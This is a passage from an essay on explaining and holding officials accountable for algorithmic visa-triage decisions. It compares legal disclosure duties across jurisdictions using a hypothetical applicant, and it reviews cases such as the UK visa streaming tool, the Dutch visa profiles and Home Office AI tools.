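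Equality law may be more useful, although the duty it imposes is owed to the public at large and gives X no personal explanation. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled against a Welsh police force that had used facial recognition without doing enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer's wish to keep its training data secret didn't excuse the force. A visa office that couldn't say whether "city C" was a proxy for ethnicity would be in a similar position.

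### American lenders and American consulates

In the United States, people refused a credit card get a better explanation than people refused a visa. Federal law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a rejection. A lender that used Model 1 would therefore have to name the previous refusal and the city, unless using the city was itself illegal discrimination. It would not have to say what change would have led to approval.

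A consular officer who finds a visa applicant inadmissible must generally cite the provision of law, with exceptions for criminal and security grounds. Many applicants for visitor visas instead receive a standard letter saying they haven't shown they will go home. Courts almost never review these decisions, and Congress has barred judicial review of eligibility decisions under ESTA, the American counterpart of ETIAS. The immigration service must normally give applicants already in the country written reasons for denying a benefit. None of these rules requires the government to disclose that a model sorted the application.

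### What each duty would get for X

The table applies each duty as if X's case fell within it, which is often the hardest part to prove.

| Duty | What moved the score? | What change would have altered the decision? | Why did training produce the pattern? | Is using it justified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU passenger data judgment | In outline; in full before a court | No | No | Yes, before a court |
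| GDPR access right | Yes | One accepted way of explaining | No | No, but X must be able to contest it |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Partly: the system's role and the decision's main elements | No | No | No |
| ETIAS refusal notice | No | No | No | Only the legal ground |
| Canadian directive | Yes | No | Partly: the source of the training data | Yes, for the decision |
| Canadian judicial review | No | No | No | Yes, for the officer's refusal |
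| British data act | Partly: "information" about the decision | No | No | No, but X can contest it |
| British equality duty | No | No | No | Partly: the office must look for bias |
| American credit law | Yes, the principal reasons | No | No | No |
| American visa refusal | No | No | No | At most the legal ground |

These laws require almost nothing to be disclosed about training to the people affected by a decision. Canada's rules come closest to requiring it, but an office could name its source as "past decisions by our officers" without looking into why the officers made those decisions. The AI Act will require providers to document where training data came from and examine the data for bias. That record goes to regulators, and the people affected have no right to see it.

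### A notice X could check

An office that wanted to answer as much as it truthfully could might send this with the news that it had flagged the file:

> Before an officer assessed your application, we used a computer model to decide how closely to check it. Your file scored 70, and we look more closely at every file that scores 50 or more. The score means that our officers refused 35 of 50 earlier applicants who, like you, had a previous visa refusal and lived in city C. It does not measure how likely you are to break the conditions of a visa. The model used only your previous refusal and your city. Without the refusal you would have scored 40, and with another city you would have scored 30, so either change would have avoided the closer check. If we have recorded either fact wrongly, you can tell us and we will correct it and run your file again. The model did not use your agent's name.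 However, all the earlier applicants from city C used that agent, and a model that used the agent instead of the city would have matched our old files equally well. We do not know why our officers refused so many of these earlier applicants, and we have not reviewed their files. An officer will now examine your application and decide. If the officer refuses it, you will receive the officer's own reasons and instructions for challenging them.

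X can verify the scores if the office allows a few test runs, and an auditor can verify the rest from the table of old files. An office worried about fraud would want to cut the third paragraph, because people from city C might start giving a cousin's address instead of their own. Under the Dun & Bradstreet approach, the office could raise this concern with a regulator or a judge, who might allow a vaguer version. It shouldn't remove the city from the explanation and still refuse X, because X would then believe that the city had played no part.

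A legal department would strike out the fifth paragraph first, and no duty in the table clearly requires it. But without it, most readers would assume that the office had a reason for treating people from city C with suspicion. The notice also leaves out any claim that using the city is fair or lawful. The office could add that claim after someone had read the 50 files and checked what else the city reveals about its residents.

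## Holding someone responsible when the explanation is incomplete

X's notice would admit that the office doesn't know why its officers refused so many people from city C. An obvious response is that an office in this position shouldn't use the model at all. Set out step by step, the argument is:

1. A public body must be able to give reasons for a decision that harms someone.
2. If a model contributed to the decision, those reasons include why the model used the data it used.
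3. No method can establish this for a complex model.
4. So public bodies should not use complex models for decisions that harm people.

The duty to give X reasons holds even if a visa is a favour that a state can grant or withhold as it likes, which is how many governments treat it. A wrongly recorded refusal still harms X, who can't correct an error that nobody mentions. The office also has its own interest in not turning away people it meant to admit.

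The argument's weak point is the phrase "why the model used the data", which must keep the same meaning throughout for the conclusion to follow. If it means which facts moved the score, an auditor can often establish that, even for a complex model, by running altered copies of X's file. If it means why training produced the pattern and whether anyone should act on it, studying the model alone can't establish that, even for Model 1, whose four numbers anyone can read. The argument would then rule out every model, however simple, that was learned from past decisions nobody has reviewed.

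### Explanations that can't carry blame

Babic and Cohen (2023) argue in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* that current methods fail for complex models. They think lawmakers shouldn't require post-hoc explanations, because these are not unique, not sincere and produced after the fact. X's file shows the lack of uniqueness, since the previous refusal gets anything from 0 to 30 points depending on the baseline. Babic and Cohen call the explanations insincere because the software composes a plausible account of the output without access to the actual reasons. They conclude that such explanations are a poor guide to future action, often miss the real reasons for a decision, and can't support judgments such as blame.

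Blame usually depends on motive. An officer who refuses an applicant over a doubtful bank statement and one who refuses the same applicant out of dislike for people from the applicant's city do the same thing, but only the second deserves resentment. Babic and Cohen say that a post-hoc explanation can't help anyone make this distinction when an algorithm decides.

They are right about explanations that use a second model to imitate the first. But the charge of insincerity doesn't fit a rerun of the deployed model, because the rerun shows what that model does. Even a sincere explanation wouldn't make it sensible to resent Model 1, which has no motives. X could reasonably blame instead the people who chose past refusals as the label, kept the city column, set the threshold at 50 and never read the 50 files. An investigator can ask them why, and can read what they wrote to one another at the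 time.

Babic and Cohen recommend models simple enough to read, and would rather openly accept any loss of accuracy than rely on explanations they call "fool's gold". With such a model, X would know what affected the score, but not what was suspicious about city C.

### Answering for the results

Doctors prescribed lithium for decades because trials showed that it worked, even though they didn't know how. Officials could likewise take responsibility for a model's results without explaining how the model produced them. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, cites legal scholars who hold that American administrative law doesn't require an intuitive link between an algorithm's inputs and a decision.

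This approach works best when somebody knows the right answer. From 2027, the British Home Office plans to use software that estimates the age of young asylum seekers from a photograph. Testers can check its estimates against people whose ages they know. In an audit by Lighthouse Reports, the technology misclassified more than a third of 16-year-olds as adults, according to The Week's *The UK's AI experiment on children seeking asylum*. A leaked official report found that its estimates for girls from sub-Saharan Africa were off by an average of 4.6 years. These figures are a strong reason not to rely on the software for those girls, even without knowing which facial features it uses.

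A visa office has no such answers for the people it refuses, so it can only compare the model with its officers. This comparison is worth making separately for each group. Model 1 would flag 15 of the 785 past applicants whom officers approved, or 1.9%. All 15 lived in city C, where officers approved only 105 people, so one in seven acceptable applicants from that city would face an unnecessary check, compared with none from elsewhere.

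With that figure, a journalist or a court could ask the head of the office to defend how the burden is distributed. The figure would not help X if a clerk had entered somebody else's refusal in X's file, because a good average can still include individual mistakes. It also would not show whether officers had judged city C fairly. To find out, the office would have to admit a random sample of the people it normally refuses and see how many break the conditions of their visas. Few ministers would want to defend such an experiment at the border, although similar experiments established lithium as a treatment.

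### Justifying the whole system

Pamuk, a political theorist at Oxford, thinks that explaining individual outputs gives power to the wrong people. A counterfactual explanation helps a person get what they want, but only by following advice they can't examine. If a child protection agency told parents that moving house would let them keep their child, the parents would have little choice but to move. Publishing technical details makes officials and the public rely on experts to interpret them, and those experts often work for the companies that built the tool.

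Pamuk proposes a *system-level justification*, in which officials publicly defend the choices behind the whole system: its purpose, what it optimises, how well it was trained to do so, and how it distributes benefits and burdens. For Model 1, it might read:

> We use this model to help our officers focus on the files they are most likely to refuse. We trained it on past refusals because we have no record of who broke visa conditions. In our old files, it picks out 35 people whom officers refused, but it also leads to 15 unnecessary checks, all on people from one city. We consider this trade-off acceptable because...

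The office would have trouble finishing the last sentence, which is a good reason to make it try.

One of Pamuk's examples is "Catch and Revoke", a policy that US Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced in March 2025. The State Department uses an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for support for "Hamas or other designated terrorist groups" and revokes the visas of those it identifies. It reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half. The government first cited a 1952 immigration law, and later only a criminal-records check. It didn't show students the evidence against them or explain how it used the tool.

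If the department had given each student a counterfactual explanation, such as "without these two phrases, you would have kept your visa", other students would have learnt which phrases to avoid, and the government would have gained more control over what they say. A list of the most heavily weighted phrases might have raised suspicions of bias, for instance if it contained verses from the Quran, but experts would have had to interpret it. Pamuk would instead ask how the developers defined "pro-Hamas", whose posts they used as training examples, whether the tool affects some nationalities more than others, and how many mistaken revocations the government will accept to catch one real sympathiser. These questions are better for judging the policy, but a student trying to recover a visa would still need to know which post the tool had flagged.

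Pamuk's evidence that such justifications work comes from Britain in 2020. After the pandemic cancelled school-leaving exams, the government used an algorithm to assign grades, and almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected. Good students at large state schools lost the most. Officials explained that they wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep each school's results in line with its past ones, which let the public trace the harm to particular choices. Protests followed, and the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned. The algorithm used no machine learning and, according to Pamuk, broke no law.

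Visa applicants are in a much weaker position than the students, who got their grades on the same day, could compare them, and had parents who vote. Pamuk wants citizens to set the standards by which they judge a system, because it acts in their name. But X isn't a citizen, and the citizens might be content for people from city C to wait longer. Pamuk keeps both political challenges and legal challenges for violations of rights, and the legal ones probably matter more for foreigners. So a justification of the system is valuable alongside reasons for the individual decision, but it is a poor substitute for them.

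### Officers' reasons have gaps too

If incomplete reasons disqualify a model, they might also disqualify immigration officers. The Independent Chief Inspector of the UK Border Agency's *A short notice inspection of Istanbul visa section* found in 2011 that officers had overlooked key evidence and had sometimes refused applicants for failing to meet requirements they couldn't have known about. In 2017 a later inspector asked for better refusal notices, according to *The Chief Inspector has published a report on entry clearance processing operations*. In 2022 the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *An inspection of juxtaposed controls*, which covers British border checks abroad, criticised poor record keeping and asked the Home Office to clarify whether it was discriminating against certain nationalities.

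People can also be sincerely wrong about their own reasons. In an experiment reported in 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned the position of the stockings, and nearly all denied that it could have influenced them. An officer who writes "insufficient assets" may be wrong in the same way about what prompted the refusal.

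A model is easier to hold to account in one respect, because an auditor can run X's file with and without the city as often as necessary, while an officer who has already read the file can't decide it afresh. But X's lawyer can question an officer, who may change their mind. One officer's prejudice also affects only that officer's cases, whereas a model applies the same rule to everyone until somebody replaces it.

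The visa office cannot use the comparison as an excuse, because Model 1 was trained on its own officers' decisions. If the officers refused those 35 people for bad reasons, training turned the refusals into a rule and left out the letters and notes that might have exposed those reasons. The more doubtful the officers' reasons were, the less anyone should trust a model that copies their decisions.

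### The defence that a human always decides

Officials usually answer such criticism by saying that a person makes the decision. An officer often does decide on the refusal, but by then triage has determined how closely the officer reads the file. Croydon's daily targets, spread over a working day of seven and a half hours, left six minutes for a green file and 18 for a red one.

Suppose 100 green files and 100 red files each include 20 forged bank statements. Officers spend six minutes on each green file and catch 8 of the forgeries, and they spend 18 minutes on each red file and catch 18. A person makes every refusal, and every refusal is correct. Yet among applicants with forged statements, red applicants are more than twice as likely to be refused as green ones, and no officer chose that difference. The refusal rates, 18% for red files and 8% for green, would also seem to confirm that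 the tool had found the riskier group.

Some systems make it even harder for people to disagree with them. The Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool (IPIC) recommends people for immigration decisions or enforcement action. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials must write an explanation if they reject a recommendation but not if they accept it, and that they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Another tool helps reviewers decide whether people on immigration bail must keep wearing GPS ankle tags. According to Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, reviewers can only accept or reject the tool's recommendation, and an automatic "harm score" sets the minimum time a person wears the tag.

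An advisory tool may also gain authority over time. The Home Office says age estimation will advise human decisions "for now". Human Rights Watch's *The UK’s Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026) warns that its role could grow, citing the London police, whose trial of facial recognition grew into routine use over a decade. One precedent doesn't make the same growth inevitable, but the Home Office's wording does little to rule it out.

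The defence would be more convincing if offices applied it to the whole process. Somebody decided how many minutes to allow for a red file, which features the model uses and where to set the threshold. If a named official had to sign and justify each of these choices, X would know whom to hold responsible for the flag as well as for the refusal.

### What brought down the streaming tool

The challenge to Britain's visa streaming tool succeeded without a technical explanation. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, and Foxglove, a legal group that works on technology, first spent a long time trying to find out how the tool worked. According to Digital Freedom Fund (2020), they learnt about its colour ratings and its use of nationality. ITPro's *Streaming AI for visa applications is biased, rights group claims* quotes Foxglove as saying the Home Office refused to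 explain more, citing an immigration exemption in the freedom of information law.

They had enough information to bring a claim. According to its lawyers at Monckton Chambers (2020), JCWI argued that using nationality was direct race discrimination, and that the feedback loop between refusals and the list of suspect nationalities made the tool irrational. The discrimination argument required knowing one input, nationality, while the irrationality argument required knowing how officials compiled the list, which no analysis of a single score would have revealed.

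When the Home Office withdrew the tool, it promised equality and data protection assessments and a redesign by 30 October 2020 (Statewatch, 2020). The withdrawal left applicants whom the tool had rated red without a ruling on their own cases.

### The Dutch visa profiles

In April 2023, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper NRC used internal documents to reveal a similar system in the Netherlands. Since 2015, the Dutch foreign ministry had been scoring applicants for short-stay visas using profiles that included nationality, sex and age, and applicants with high scores faced more intensive checks. The documents also showed that the ministry's own data protection officer had urged it to stop profiling people by nationality and sex. The ministry denied discriminating and said that its staff, not the profiles, decided applications.

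As in the British case, the list of features mattered more than their weights. But the list couldn't show how many people were sent for intensive checks because of their nationality alone, which a technical analysis could have measured. It also couldn't show whether those checks led to extra refusals. The ministry could have tested that by giving officials matched files with and without the high score. The two results would have shown whether the ministry's defence was sound.

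### The Home Office's newer tools

Britain now has many more such systems. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the Open Rights Group published on 27 October, lists tools that the Home Office is testing or using. They include software that searches migrants' phones and a tool that flags possible sham marriages, as well as IPIC, age estimation and asylum summaries. Chiusi also says that the authorities pressured at least one researcher to withdraw published findings.

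The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2021) found that the version of the Home Office's marriage tool introduced in April 2019 was developed using machine learning on three years of past referrals. The legal charity Public Law Project obtained documents showing that the tool rated Bulgarian, Greek, Romanian and Albanian people red much more often than others. The Home Office wouldn't disclose all the tool's risk factors. In a dispute over access to information, a tribunal agreed that "there will be some indirect discrimination", and Public Law Project began a legal challenge. Its case relies on outcomes by nationality, since outsiders can't check which factors produce them.

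IPIC may not involve a learned model, because its recommendations follow predefined "business rules". Officials could presumably read those rules, so the obstacle is secrecy. Privacy International spent a year requesting information, and in August 2025 complained to the data protection regulator, using redacted assessments, manuals and training guides. Its best evidence about human review is that accepted and rejected recommendations are treated differently, which it learned from the manuals without having to analyse the algorithm.

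Even less is known about Cerberus, a project meant to identify unknown threats at the border. Electronic Immigration Network's *Report warns use of AI in immigration system* quotes Chiusi's complaint that the public can't tell whether Cerberus uses rules or machine learning. Nobody can say whether the system is hard to explain until the Home Office discloses which it uses.

Critics of the asylum summaries can cite the error rate from the Home Office's own trial. The Home Office also admitted, in reply to a parliamentary question, that it hadn't followed the principles in the government's AI Playbook, according to a briefing by the Open Rights Group.

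In response to Chiusi's report, the Home Office said that AI is only one of the tools it uses to protect borders and doesn't replace human decisions, according to UA.News, citing the Guardian. That may well be accurate, but it doesn't address MP Pete Wishart's complaint, quoted by the Open Rights Group, that asylum seekers can't challenge AI output unless they know AI was used.

Critics in these disputes used lists of inputs, outcomes by group, manuals and leaked tests. None relied on a feature attribution or a trace of training data. This is only weak evidence that technical explanations add little, because the disputes that reach the public are mostly ones where the problem was visible without them, such as a tool that used nationality openly. If a network inferred nationality from other facts, a list of inputs would not reveal the problem, and only a test of the model would.

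### What the remedies would cost

The easiest remedy is to publish the features a model uses and its error rates for each group. Offices object that applicants would game the system. That risk depends on the feature, since people can give a false address but can't easily fake a nationality or hide a refusal that the office recorded. An ICO decision notice on IPIC shows how far the worry can extend, because it compares the risk of releasing details of that tool with the risk of releasing the criteria for marriage referrals. Privacy International replies that nobody could game a system just by knowing what kinds of recommendation it makes.

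To measure error rates, the office may have to record sensitive facts, such as ethnicity, that it doesn't collect now. Figures for small groups will also be imprecise. With 105 approved applicants from city C, the rate of unnecessary checks is 14%, give or take 7 percentage points. With 20 applicants, the margin would be about 15 points, so for many nationalities the office would have to combine several years of files.

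Independent auditors could see what the office won't publish. They would need access to the model and the old case files and, given what Chiusi reports about the researcher, a guaranteed right to publish their conclusions. The office would have to pay for trained staff with security clearance. Even with access, auditors may disagree. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania was unusually open about its child welfare screening tool. According to Pamuk, one commissioned evaluation found no significant racial bias, while other researchers found racial disparities that were smaller in practice only because staff mistrusted the tool. Even when auditors can measure a disparity, a court or a legislature still has to decide whether it is acceptable.

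Shifting the burden of proof to the office would put it at a disadvantage when it can't explain the pattern. At present, X would usually have to show that the pattern is unjustified, using records that only the office holds. European equality law already reverses the burden in some cases. In the *Danfoss* case of 1989, the European Court of Justice ruled that if an employer's pay system is completely opaque and women earn less on average, the employer must prove that the system doesn't discriminate. Under a similar rule, X would point out that Model 1 flags 50 of 200 applicants from city C and none of 800 from elsewhere. The office would then have to produce agent A's forgeries or some other good reason, and would lose if it had destroyed the files.

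Such a rule would sometimes block the use of a sound pattern that nobody had documented. It could also produce false alarms. An office that compares 100 nationalities at the usual 5% significance level should expect about five to stand out by chance, so a court would have to require a large and persistent difference before shifting the burden. Applicants couldn't use the rule unless offices published figures by group.

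Limits on use are the most certain protection, but they probably also sacrifice the most of a model's usefulness. An office can use a model only to approve people, as Canada does, or forbid decisions based on the model alone, as a report covered by EIN recommends for age estimation. It can also remove features it can't justify. The old files give a rough estimate of what would be lost by removing city C. If officers have time for 50 close checks, using Model 1 to choose whom to check would find 35 people whom officers would refuse. Choosing at random from everyone with a previous refusal would find 19, and choosing at random from all applicants would find about 11. Dropping the city would therefore miss 16 refusals for every 50 checks, which is a loss only if those refusals were right.

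The office could investigate that before deciding. At Croydon's pace for red applications, an officer could reread the 50 files behind X's score in two days, and a careful review at a quarter of that speed would take eight. The Canadian visitor visa model for China was larger, with 164 rules, and rereading 50 files for each would take one officer 328 working days at the faster pace, or about a year and a half. A department that handles so many visa applications could spare that time.
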